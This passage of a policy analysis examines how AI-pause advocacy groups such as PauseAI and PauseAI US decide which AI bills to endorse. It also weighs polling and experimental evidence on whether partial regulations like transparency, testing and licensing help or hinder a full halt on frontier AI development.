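ITIF also warned that Americans would lose medical and scientific advances. Casar answered such criticism by saying that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. Narrow medical systems below the threshold could continue. But a pause on general models would delay any medical research that depended on them, so the sponsors would have to argue that the pause was worth the delay.

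### The next Congress

The Associated Press considered the bill unlikely to pass a Congress with Republican majorities. In the week the sponsors released the text, Trump told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Neither chamber appears to have voted on the bill since. It will lapse in early January 2027, along with the moratorium bill and the FRONTIER Act, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce all three.

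Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections and will take control in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects this to leave the patchwork of state laws in place, but thinks it could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Sanders and Casar are likely to get more attention, but they would still need votes from Democrats who have so far shown more interest in audits than in a halt, and Trump could veto whatever they passed. A federal transparency law is much more likely to pass, so the pause groups' most immediate concern in the new Congress may be whether that law lets states set stricter rules.

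## How the groups decide what to endorse

None of the main pause groups appears to have endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, which would immediately halt advanced AI development, but PauseAI US endorsed the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which would only require developers to submit their models for testing. So the groups don't choose bills solely by how close they come to a halt. PauseAI has explained its choices most fully, in a strategy post that da Rui and Fournes published in mid-2026, partly to raise money.

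### One demand, with the drafting left to others

PauseAI aims to prevent a catastrophe. Da Rui and Fournes call the pause "an instrument, not our end goal" and write that PauseAI would back a better way of preventing catastrophe if one emerged. They campaign for a pause because it would be the most direct way to gain time and is easy to understand. They argue that a movement "needs one clear, defensible demand" and can't rally behind a list of carefully qualified policies.

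PauseAI organises voters and leaves most of the policy drafting to others, because its leaders think politicians may not act on AI risk if their voters haven't raised it. A member of the European Parliament might hear an excellent briefing on the subject, believe most of it and still do nothing, since acting would use up political capital. If voters had been writing to her about AI for six months, the same briefing might persuade her to act. Fournes, who used to work in quantitative finance, compares her to a fund manager, who can keep his clients if he loses money along with everyone else but risks losing them if he alone loses money. PauseAI's leaders believe that organised voters would help any serious safety policy, whether or not it included a pause.

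That is plausible for the general political climate but less so for a particular bill. Legislators' offices count the calls they get about a bill before a vote, and people call only if someone tells them the bill is worth supporting. Da Rui and Fournes give no test for which policies are serious. PauseAI could act quickly with such a test, because its chapters use an online tool that lets supporters send a politician a personalised email in under a minute. In the federation's first coordinated campaign, around an AI summit in India, twelve chapters generated thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries.

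In the discussion under *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, PauseAI's leaders responded to a counterexample, an executive ban on Anthropic's Fable model that no public movement had demanded. They conceded that politicians sometimes act without organised voters behind them. But they said that another executive can reverse such an overnight decision just as quickly, and that a lasting international pause would need much broader support.

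### Moyer's four roles

Da Rui and Fournes take their division of labour from Bill Moyer, an American strategist of social movements. In his Movement Action Plan, Moyer argued that a lasting movement needs people in four roles at the same time, and tends to stall if one role is missing or crowds out the others. They apply the roles to AI as follows:

- Citizens understand the problem and treat concern about it as normal. Scientists and science communicators belong here because they spread that understanding.
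- Change agents organise citizens into groups that politicians notice. PauseAI claims this role.
- Reformers work inside institutions, where they brief politicians and draft policy. ControlAI and MIRI are the examples.
- Rebels force an issue onto the public agenda through defiance. Da Rui and Fournes have in mind groups that draw on general hostility to AI. They say PauseAI's own protests serve to show how many people support it and how serious they are.

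Da Rui and Fournes describe the division of labour among the groups as a rule of thumb, and it doesn't make anyone responsible for telling PauseAI's supporters when a partial measure deserves their help. ControlAI and MIRI have put much of their drafting into treaties, while other organisations usually write the more modest bills. SB 1047, for example, had three sponsors, none of them a pause group. The gap is partly due to a lack of money. Da Rui and Fournes write that with about $1 million a year, PauseAI would hire a policy director to make its demands more rigorous and run grassroots lobbying campaigns.

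One reader of the post passed on a worry from a group chat, which they did not fully share, that more skilled political operators might take over whatever public support the movement built. For example, AI companies could set up a sham self-regulatory body, get it a seat on the official panel that approves research, and use that seat to block everyone else's research. A PauseAI representative answered that a single clear demand makes tampering easy to spot. This is more true of a pause than of a partial measure, because anyone can see whether a law stops training, but only a careful reader will notice that a committee has replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care".

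The discussion also includes one example of how the federation handles a new proposal. A volunteer suggested ethical investment guidelines that would account for a company's contribution to catastrophic risk. A PauseAI Australia director liked the idea and took it to a meeting of national chapters. Within minutes, a representative with experience in climate campaigns warned that companies could use such guidelines to look responsible without changing much.

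### The charter and the name

Until late 2025, about twenty people shaped PauseAI's direction, and different ones turned up at each meeting. A small paid executive team now runs the organisation and reports to a board, while senior volunteers and chapter leaders advise.

Under PauseAI's charter, a few people in one city can form a local group, but they need approval before PauseAI lists them on its website or shares its resources. A chapter is a more established body that has shown it can run sustained campaigns. Every chapter adopts PauseAI's values, mission statement, public positions, messaging guidance and code of conduct. It can add to these but not contradict them, and PauseAI can revoke its licence to use the name if it breaks this rule. Chapters decide almost everything else themselves, and PauseAI leaves national lobbying to its national groups.

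A chapter can therefore back a partial measure that the federation has never discussed. PauseAI Germany collected signatures from 152 professors for a statement asking the government to support red lines. PauseAI UK has launched a campaign for an AI liability bill, which it considers the most useful law Britain could realistically pass soon. It has also proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill so that Britain's AI Security Institute would hear about attacks that use AI in new ways. PauseAI UK says it pushes measures like these because they make AI safer directly and because they can increase its own influence or credibility. These are the clearest criteria that any part of the federation appears to have published, although they don't specify how much safety or influence is enough.

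The licence gives PauseAI no control over PauseAI US, which is fully independent. When PauseAI objected to the conduct of the American group's leaders in 2026, it could only announce that it "officially disendorses" them, according to *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*. The bills those leaders supported do not seem to have been a reason for the decision.

### How the other groups choose

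PauseAI US campaigns for partial bills more readily than the other protest groups do. It describes its work as grassroots organizing and lobbying, and it also pursues "legal strategies to slow AI". In 2024 it was helping the law professor Gabriel Weil develop a version of SB 1047 with strict liability, which they hoped to put to California's voters in 2026. It also works with the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, whose members mainly want control over digital copies of themselves. Holly Elmore calls PauseAI US a coalition of people who want a pause for whatever reason, so a bill can appeal to its members without mentioning extinction.

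PauseAI US, which Elmore leads, appears not to have published criteria for endorsing bills. Felix De Simone ran its lobbying in 2024, and by November that year he had spoken to 16 congressional offices, mostly about loss of control and a treaty. A September 2024 lobbying kit, which included a letter on PauseAI letterhead, contained a booklet of legislative ideas but stated that draft legislation "will NOT be included".

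MIRI values weaker laws as stepping stones to stronger ones, so it would presumably be much less interested in a bill that taught officials nothing about advanced models. ControlAI, which follows what Transformer calls an "inside game" strategy, has fought for rules well short of a halt, notably the EU's duties for general-purpose models.

Stop AI has five co-leaders and still concentrates on demonstrations at AI companies' San Francisco headquarters, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). There appears to be no record of it lobbying for a partial law, but that doesn't mean it refuses on principle to support one.

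### OpenAI and the military, 2024

PauseAI US organised a protest outside OpenAI's San Francisco office on 12 February 2024. Elmore had planned it as a general protest. Then OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, and TIME reported that OpenAI would take on the Pentagon as a client. Elmore made ending OpenAI's work with the Pentagon the protest's "small ask", a topical demand that gives journalists a reason to come. The "big ask" was still a pause. Elmore told a reporter about both demands, according to VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office opposing military AI and AGI*.

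In the announcement, Elmore wrongly accused OpenAI of changing its charter, the document that sets out the company's mission. OpenAI had changed only the rules for using its public services. Elmore corrected the text, added a note about the error and told the protesters' group chat.

Mikhail Samin, who attended the protest, thought the correction missed the main problem. In *An EA used deceptive messaging to advance her project*, Samin (2024) objected that the announcement didn't say the Pentagon work consisted of open-source cybersecurity tools and talks about preventing suicide among veterans. OpenAI still prohibited using its services to develop weapons. Even the old policy would not have stopped OpenAI from signing a separate military contract, so the change mattered less than the announcement implied. Samin wrote that three or four pro-Palestinian activists came because they thought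 OpenAI's military work might be helping Israel.

Elmore found the word "deceptive" hurtful and unjustified. The work's cybersecurity purpose did not reassure her, because she thought that if OpenAI could drop one limit for convenience, it might drop the ban on weapons next. She also said she had not expected readers to assume that the work involved combat. But Samin had warned her in January that people without the context might be misled, and at least one other reader found the wording significantly misleading. Whatever Elmore intended, the announcement was poor campaigning, because supporters who learned the details had less reason to attend.

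The choice of demand was also doubtful. One sympathiser stayed away partly because they saw little reason to believe that military contracts made extinction more likely. Ending the contracts would not have slowed OpenAI's research. The demand did attract attention, with dozens of people from PauseAI US and a group called No AGI attending, according to The Decoder's *Pause AI and No AGI activists protest against AGI outside OpenAI office*. OpenAI kept working with the military and in June 2025 won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

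### Google DeepMind's safety promises, 2025

The following year, PauseAI chose a narrow demand much closer to its main concern. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google had promised to test its frontier models and be open about the process, including any government involvement. On 25 March 2025, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most advanced model, without a safety report. Weeks later it published a short account of its internal tests. It then added that outside testers had taken part, but didn't name them.

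On 30 June PauseAI held what was then its biggest protest, at Google DeepMind's London office. It demanded that Google count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timetable for future safety reports, and identify the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model (PauseAI, *The Google DeepMind Protest*, 2025). PauseAI added that its ultimate goal was a moratorium.

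PauseAI had also prepared its accusations more carefully than Elmore had in 2024. In background notes for an open letter, it said that Google had broken one promise in spirit, by reporting late, and another explicitly, by not stating whether governments had tested the model. *60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge* reports that members of PauseAI UK emailed their MPs to ask them to sign the letter. Sixty British parliamentarians had signed by the time PauseAI published it on 29 August, according to Nolan (2025) in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. They included the former defence secretary Des Browne.

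Google told TIME that it had given the model to the AI Security Institute only after releasing it. A couple of months after the letter, Google gave the institute Gemini 3 Pro before release. PauseAI UK says the letter may have led to this. The timing fits, but Google may have planned the change anyway. Early access was not among PauseAI's three demands, which all concerned what Google tells the public. There appears to be no record of Google agreeing to those demands.

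The campaign did more for PauseAI UK itself. That December, several of the MPs who had signed the letter spoke in a parliamentary debate on AI safety that PauseAI UK had proposed and helped organise. PauseAI UK says the letter helped establish its voice in British AI policy. The campaign's demand was that a company keep its word, which politicians could support without taking a position on a pause.

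### What the choices have in common

The groups' conduct on SB 1047 and on federal preemption of state laws is a better guide to their priorities than their general statements.

Whether a measure would slow AI development explains little about which measures the groups endorse. SB 1047 would hardly have slowed a careful company, yet PauseAI US asked its supporters to phone legislators about it. The group also campaigned against federal preemption of state laws that don't slow training either.

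Strengthening the government's ability to act fits both campaigns better. SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general see safety plans and sue over violations, and defeating preemption kept the states free to pass stronger laws. In October 2025, PauseAI UK screened a documentary about SB 1047 in Parliament to show MPs what a British law might contain. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also gave states new powers, but PauseAI US seems not to have campaigned for either.

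Both campaigns also gave volunteers something useful to do before a deadline. PauseAI US held online workshops where people wrote to California's legislators about SB 1047, and a phone call about either issue took only minutes. Such tasks may keep members active and attract new ones, but there appear to be no figures showing that either campaign did.

Alliances help explain which federal bills the groups endorse. PauseAI US calls itself "avowedly bipartisan", and the bill it endorsed had a Republican and a Democratic sponsor. Opposition to preemption also crossed party lines. Sanders' two bills came from the left, and the group could have lost Republican contacts by endorsing them. PauseAI US has not given this as its reason for not endorsing them, and it may have disagreed with parts of the bills.

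The groups differ most over the risk that people will mistake a partial measure for the goal. PauseAI US accepted that risk in its appeal on SB 1047, which never mentioned a pause. The risk was smaller in opposing preemption, because people are unlikely to mistake keeping states' power to pass laws for a full solution. By 2026 PauseAI US was asking for both the goal and a partial measure. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* describes volunteers who asked Congress for a treaty first and offered the testing bill as a compromise.

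PauseAI worries about this more, and has some reason to. In the discussion of the strategy post, a PauseAI Australia director estimated that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. Da Rui and Fournes wrote that people who came to a London march in February 2026 because of present harms had "converged on the pause ask of their own accord". A participant disputed this, saying that the organisers had agreed on the demand beforehand and that PauseAI's own speaker had not mentioned extinction.

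### Money, charity law and violence

These organisations are very small. PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 since 2023, across more than fifteen countries, and said in mid-2026 that its money would run out in October. It needs about $300,000 a year to survive, and PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year. PauseAI US had three staff when it set a fundraising goal of $1 million for 2026, according to *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*. Organisations of this size can't follow every bill through every amendment, so when they take no position on one, the reason may sometimes be limited capacity rather than strategy.

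American charity law also affects how the groups campaign. PauseAI US is a charity that may spend roughly a fifth of its budget on lobbying. In late 2024 it planned to spend just under $300,000 a year, so its limit would have been a little under $60,000. Volunteers who phone their representatives use very little of that, but a professional lobbyist could use all of it. Protests over a company's conduct, like the one at OpenAI, don't normally count as lobbying. PauseAI US had applied to set up a separate action fund, which could lobby more freely.

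Funders limit the groups less predictably. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a major funder of AI safety work, gave PauseAI US nothing in its main round, which left the group with only enough money to last until the end of the year. A commenter on *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* wrote that the fund had blocked all grants for advocacy and for anything resembling a call for violence, defined so broadly that it included jokes by fictional characters. If this one person's account is right, avoiding controversial bills would not have restored the funding, because the fund objected to advocacy itself.

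The groups have also had to distance themselves from violence. Elmore told Fortune that she had thrown out Stop AI's founders over their plans for illegal protests. In November 2025 Stop AI reported that a senior member had allegedly renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague, and it warned the authorities and AI companies. On 10 April 2026 someone attacked the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with an incendiary weapon. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and said that the suspect had joined the group's public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages there. He had also joined Stop AI's forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI said it told him that it would, and that he then stopped posting.

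PauseAI refuses to work with anyone who advocates violence, and its *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* argues that a peaceful, welcoming community lowers the risk of violence. PauseAI is also cautious about allies who have done nothing violent. Da Rui and Fournes don't want it to look like a rebel group, and they note that parts of the industry are trying to portray local opponents of data centres as saboteurs or foreign agents. This concern may help explain why PauseAI stayed away from Sanders' data centre bill.

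## Do partial measures help or hinder a halt?

PauseAI US asks Congress for a treaty and offers a testing bill as a compromise, while PauseAI keeps to one demand. The two groups differ partly because they expect different things to follow a small victory. No country has halted AI development, so nobody can check directly which group is right. The available evidence is a few laws that were expanded after they passed, experiments on climate policy and protest, and polls about AI.

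### How a small law could lead to a larger one

Suppose a state passes a law that only requires developers to report serious incidents. To handle the reports, the state sets up an office and hires people who understand frontier models. After two years, the office has records of incidents that outsiders would never have heard about. A legislator who wants to require approval before release can then call the office's director as a witness, reuse the first law's definition of a frontier model, and assign the approvals to the office's existing staff. Opponents can no longer argue that the state has nobody able to judge a model.

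The law may also create its own supporters. Once it requires audits, auditing firms will lobby against repeal to protect their income. Developers that already pay to comply may want their rivals to pay too. The legislators who sponsored the law have a reason to defend it and may want to extend it.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder, gives two examples from other fields of laws that were later extended. California legislators passed a privacy law within a week to keep a tougher one off the ballot. Voters extended the law anyway two years later, and about twenty other states have adopted similar laws. Britain's Online Safety Act grew out of a campaign about harm to children on social media. Ministers can add offences to it without a new act, and the government has extended it to AI chatbots.

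Both laws expanded by adding similar duties, and neither led to a ban on the business it regulated. The California case also supports the substitution view, since legislators passed the milder law to avoid the stricter one and did avoid it for two years.

### How a small law could use up the pressure

Voters who hear that the government has passed an AI safety law may reasonably assume that someone is now checking the models. They may then stop phoning their representatives, and journalists may move on to other subjects. Public pressure was already weak, at least until the autumn of 2026. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken that May and June, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A politician would not need to do much to satisfy so few determined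 voters.

Partial measures can also use up political support that a halt would need. A sponsor who persuades a reluctant committee chair to let one AI bill through may have no favours left for the next. Companies that have accepted an audit can argue that they have already conceded enough. The groups' own resources are limited too, and an organisation with three staff can't run two national campaigns at once.

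Companies that comply with a partial measure look more legitimate, and some of the measure's new supporters would oppose a halt. An auditing firm, for example, wants stricter audits but needs new models to audit.

A reporting law might delay a halt at first and make one easier later, because relief would probably be greatest in the first months, while an office needs years to build expertise. The later benefit would be of little use to people who expect developers to lose control of AI within a few years.

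### Karnofsky's doubts about a partial pause

In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote that the world would pause AI development immediately if it were up to him. But he feared that campaigning for a full pause might produce a partial one that made matters worse. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

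He worried most about a ban with gaps. Suppose developers' computing power and the efficiency of their methods would each normally triple every year. During a two-year ban on larger training runs, researchers could keep improving their methods, so by the end they would get nine times as much from the same computation. If companies had kept buying chips to serve their customers, they could also use nine times as much computation as soon as the ban ended. They would catch up with where they would have been without the ban, but much of the progress would come in one jump, leaving less time to notice new dangers.

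He also feared that research would move to countries without a ban, and that loose enforcement would restrain only the developers who cared about safety. If nothing bad happened during the pause, people might decide that its supporters had "cried wolf".

Karnofsky thought an American law against training runs larger than the biggest so far would probably be good if it had broad public support, even with weak enforcement and no international agreement, because it would show other countries how seriously the United States took the danger. He thought a poorly enforced pause by executive order would be bad, because the next president would probably overturn it. He had little confidence in either judgement. His argument is therefore mainly about how long a pause would last and how many people would support it, and it hardly applies to laws that don't pause anything.

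He preferred policies in which companies promise to pause if their models reach certain dangerous abilities before adequate safeguards are ready. People who disagreed about the size of the risk could still agree on the conditions for pausing. He acknowledged that governments might simply write the companies' policies into law and go no further, but thought it wrong to oppose an improvement just because people might mistake it for a solution.

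California's SB 53 did much of what he had warned about by letting developers set the limits in their own safety plans. But New York's legislature had already passed a stricter bill, so company policies did not stop every legislator from asking for more.

### Gorz's test

The philosopher André Gorz considered a similar problem in *Strategy for Labor*, first published in French in 1964. Socialists disagreed about whether winning concessions from employers brought socialism closer or made capitalism easier to bear. Gorz thought it depended on the concession. A "reformist reform" asks only for what the existing system can comfortably grant. A "non-reformist reform" starts from what people need and shifts power to them, which helps them win the next reform. For example, a pay rise leaves the employer in control of the factory, while a right to set the speed of the production line gives workers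 some of that control.

For AI, the test of a non-reformist reform is whether it lets anyone other than the developer block the next model. SB 53 does not. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, would have let the attorney general ask a court to stop a dangerous release. Governor Hochul's amendments removed that power, which by this test made the act a reformist reform.

A licensing law passes the test only if the regulator may refuse an application because the model is dangerous. Even then, the regulator can leave that power unused for years, and companies can win the regulator over. Gorz thought that the system would absorb a reform unless an organised movement used it. PauseAI similarly says that politicians need organised voters behind them.

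### Do mild measures reduce support for strong ones?

The best experimental evidence for the substitution view is about climate policy. In 2019, David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein published six experiments on whether a mild measure reduces support for a carbon tax. The measure was a "nudge" that would enroll households in renewable electricity by default and let them opt out.

In the first three experiments, some participants chose between the tax and nothing, while others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither. Because the second group could choose both, support for the tax should have been the same in the two groups unless the nudge displaced it. The later experiments mainly varied which measure people considered first.

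| What the researchers compared | Participants | Support for the tax alone or first | Support with the nudge available or first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax with and without the nudge | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| The same, repeated | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| The same, with the tax's costs stressed | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| Costs stressed again, new participants | 402 | 45% | 26% |
| Costs stressed, but a nudge about pensions | 400 | 44% | 44% |
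| Tax first or nudge first | 409 | 61% | 43% |
| Tax first or nudge first, among graduates of a public policy school | 321 | 76% | 59% |
| Tax first or nudge first, repeated | 379 | 70% | 60% |

The second, third and last comparisons were each too uncertain to count as evidence alone, but all point the same way. The average effect across the climate experiments was 0.30 standard deviations, which researchers usually regard as fairly small. The pension nudge made no difference, so people were not simply reluctant to choose two policies. The effect ran in only one direction, since considering the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge.

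In the last experiment, the researchers told some participants that the nudge would do little about total emissions. Support for the tax among them was 72%, compared with 60% among people who considered the nudge first without this information. Support for the nudge hardly changed. A pause group could apply this by saying how little a small bill would do whenever it campaigns for one. PauseAI US's appeal for SB 1047 did not include such a statement.

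These were hypothetical choices made within minutes, so they can't show what happens in the years after a law passes. The comparison with AI is still fair, because a transparency law, like the nudge, places almost no burden on the public, while a halt would deprive people of something they might want, such as new medicines.

### What polls on AI show

A June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters comes closest to repeating this comparison for AI. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports the poll, and the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the wording. The ban option was close to PauseAI's demand. It would outlaw building systems "more powerful than those currently in existence" until more research had proved them safe. The "Regulatory guardrails" option would require companies to adopt safety and security standards for their most advanced models and to prevent those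 models from "evading human control". The "No regulation" option would hold the people using the models responsible for illegal activity.

Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred guardrails to the ban by 66% to 21%. Support for banning a local data centre fell less, from 57% when the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules to 38% when the alternative came with guardrails.

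These figures are weaker evidence of substitution than the climate experiments, because voters could not choose both options. The poll also described guardrails that sounded very effective and required more than any state law does. Someone who believed that companies could be made to keep AI under control would have had little reason to want a ban.

In the same poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans "until they can demonstrate they can control them". The ban option had a similar condition. If everyone answered both questions, at least 61% of voters supported the condition but did not choose the ban over guardrails. Some of the 82% support may be weak, because people tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements. But many voters seem to want the same result as pause groups and to hope that ordinary regulation can deliver it.

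An earlier survey for the Future of Life Institute let people support several approaches. It covered 2,000 American adults in September and October 2025, according to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development and 64% supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe. At least 37% must therefore have supported both, so at least 58% of those who favoured a pause also favoured a partial measure.

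Some of that overlap does not reflect a considered view. Among people who work in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development, yet heavily regulated development was the group's most popular option. Some of these respondents must have supported both, although the two are opposites.

Public opinion may have moved towards stronger measures since June, after hacking incidents over the summer and warnings from employees in September. That month, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported majority support for a bill that would immediately halt advanced AI development. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development without stopping it. Both results could be right if voters see a pause as a way to slow development.

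In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported an Associated Press poll in which 64% called the pace of development "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) adds that eight in ten thought the government should make keeping AI under human control a priority. The laws in California, New York and Illinois don't slow AI development, so they may relieve less of the public pressure to slow it than the substitution view suggests. Voters who think AI is moving too fast will still think so next year, unless they wrongly believe the laws have slowed it.

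### Does asking for a halt help smaller bills or taint them?

PauseAI US expects its demand for a halt to make moderate measures look respectable. In an online discussion, one sceptic argued that the demand may discredit them instead, because opponents can quote someone who says "I want a Pause, but I am willing to negotiate" against every bill that person supports. They can claim that a modest reporting rule is the first step in a plan to destroy America's lead in AI. The sceptic thought campaigners should ask only for basic reporting and transparency, which is harder to attack.

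Another participant replied that if the whole safety movement takes one cautious position, it leaves no room for anything bolder. Opponents may also exaggerate whatever campaigners say, as they did over SB 1047, which no pause group sponsored. But campaigners who publicly support a pause give opponents better material to use against them.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments, one on animal rights and one on the climate, that tested the effect of a radical group on a moderate one. The 2,772 participants first read about a campaign group whose aims and methods the researchers varied, and then about a second, moderate group that was the same for everyone.

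When the first group used radical methods, such as damaging property or throwing stones at employees' cars, support for the second group rose by about 0.14 standard deviations in each experiment. Radical aims had no clear effect on support for the second group, but they reduced support for the group that held them. In the animal rights experiment, average support for the first group was 4.46 when it wanted better conditions on farms, but 2.53 when it wanted to end all use of animals for food.

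PauseAI has radical aims and lawful methods, so these experiments give little reason to think that its demand makes a moderate group more or less popular. Stop AI's blockades are closer to the methods that had an effect, but PauseAI and PauseAI US reject illegal protest.

The experiments did not test the main danger in the sceptic's argument, which is that opponents will claim the two groups are really one. Simpson and colleagues say such a claim could weaken the benefit or even reverse it. PauseAI US is especially exposed to this claim because it asks for both the treaty and the smaller bill. A separate organisation that supported only the bill could truthfully say it had never asked for a halt.

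A survey about a real protest found a similar pattern. Social Change Lab's *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate* describes the data behind a 2024 journal article by Markus Ostarek and colleagues. YouGov questioned the same 1,415 British people before and after the group Just Stop Oil blocked the M25, the motorway around London, for a week in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, by 0.09 points for each extra point of awareness. Average awareness rose by only about 0.2 points, so the protest can't explain much of the rise.

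Those people did not become more supportive of climate policies. If anything, the link was slightly negative, though it could easily have been chance. Support for climate policies rose generally, which may be because an international climate summit took place during the survey. The lack of a positive link is discouraging for a pause group, because a more popular moderate organisation is useful only if it leads to stronger policy.

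Other experiments had mixed results. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, found that a radical group increased support for moderates in a British experiment with 485 people. In an American experiment with 455 people, it reduced support for the radicals instead. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two more studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, in which disruptive protests alienated people from the activists but did not reduce support for climate action.

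A demand for a halt could also help by frightening companies and legislators, whatever the public thinks, as the tougher privacy measure did in California. The strict-liability ballot measure that PauseAI US had hoped for could have created similar pressure. But the threat has to be credible to work, and a halt is not yet much of a threat because hardly any legislators support it.

Smaller demands also attract people who aren't moved by fear of extinction. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a trial that Social Change Lab ran in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. The researchers measured how willing participants were to act after reading about different harms from AI. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job losses scored 58 and human extinction 14. A campaign on data centres or liability could therefore recruit far more people than one on extinction,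 but many of them might stop campaigning once they had won.

### What carries over from climate policy

The most developed case for the stepping-stone view comes from research on climate policy. Jonas Meckling and colleagues argued in 2017 that California and the European Union succeeded by supporting clean energy before putting a price on carbon. In their account, the early support made the technology cheaper and created companies and workers with an interest in tougher rules, so the carbon price met less resistance. In 2018 Michael Pahle and colleagues used Germany and California to show how early policies can remove obstacles to later ones, such as high costs, hostile industries and weak institutions.

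The point about institutions applies well to AI. An office with experience inspecting AI models makes a stricter law easier to enforce, just as an agency that already measures emissions makes a carbon price easier to collect.

The part about business interests applies poorly to AI. A solar company gains when the government taxes coal, so with each climate measure, more firms want the next one. Hardly anyone in the AI industry would gain from a halt on frontier models. The main exceptions might be companies that track chips or inspect data centres, which would have plenty of work under a treaty. Measures that pay for such work could create a small industry with an interest in enforcing a halt.

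Giving up the next model will also probably cost businesses more as they come to depend on AI, so a halt could become harder to win each year, even as the state gets better at enforcing one. Coal, by contrast, became cheaper to give up because the price of clean energy fell as countries used more of it.

The biggest difference is time. Germany guaranteed payments for renewable electricity from 1991, and the EU's carbon market opened in 2005. California set a renewable energy target in 2002 and began enforcing its carbon market in 2013. The AI Policy Institute notes that the length of tasks AI can complete by itself has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster since 2024. Even at the slower rate, it would double nearly nineteen times in the eleven years between California's two policies.

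AI laws have moved faster than climate laws did. Illinois added a mandatory audit only nine months after California passed SB 53. But even at that pace, getting from an audit to a power to refuse a model would take several more steps, and using that power would take several more years.

### Which measures are likeliest to lead to a halt

The table sets out what each measure would contribute to a later halt, and how it might get in the way.

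| Measure | What it would contribute | How it might get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | An authority that can refuse the next model | Routine approvals that make each model look safe |
| The EU's rules | Inspectors, and the power to remove a model from the market | Years of leaving models on sale |
| Compulsory federal testing | Officials who can assess models, and a plan for licensing | Test results that companies can advertise |
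| Limits on releasing weights | Fewer copies beyond the reach of a treaty | More customers for the leading closed developers |
| Outside audits | Trained inspectors | An industry that needs new models to audit |
| Transparency laws | A public record of promises and incidents | An impression that the state supervises development |
| Liability | Evidence from lawsuits, and sometimes court orders | A price for harm that rich developers can pay |
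| A data centre moratorium | Limits on computing power, and organised local opponents | A rush to build when it ends |

Of these measures, licensing is the most likely to lead to a halt, because legislators would only need to change the standard of proof for getting a license. It is also the hardest to win, because companies recognize this and oppose it. The EU has the closest thing to a licensing power today, though only within its own market.

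Of the measures the groups could realistically win, mandatory testing is the best candidate for helping to bring about a halt. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would give officials practice in evaluating models. Its deadline for an oversight plan also partly addresses the worry that a partial measure would relieve pressure for a halt, because it would bring the subject back to Congress within a year. Legislators could easily add a similar deadline to any transparency law.

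Limits on releasing model weights and better security for unreleased weights would do little to build political support for a halt. They are still urgent for anyone who wants a halt, because nobody can recover weights once they have been copied, whereas a later legislature could still pass the other measures.

Audits and transparency laws are more likely to lead to stricter rules of the same kind. They could help a halt indirectly if they exposed something alarming, as the disclosures about the hacking incidents did in July 2026. Liability suits could also expose alarming evidence in court, and Florida's request for an injunction against OpenAI shows that a suit can sometimes target development itself. But if developers can pay for the harm they cause, liability may make the public more willing to let them continue.

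Of the measures listed, the data centre moratorium is closest to Karnofsky's partial pause, because training methods would keep improving during it and construction could surge when it ended. It is the only measure whose local supporters are already organised, but pause groups would have to persuade them to keep supporting it before electricity companies and developers offered them a deal.
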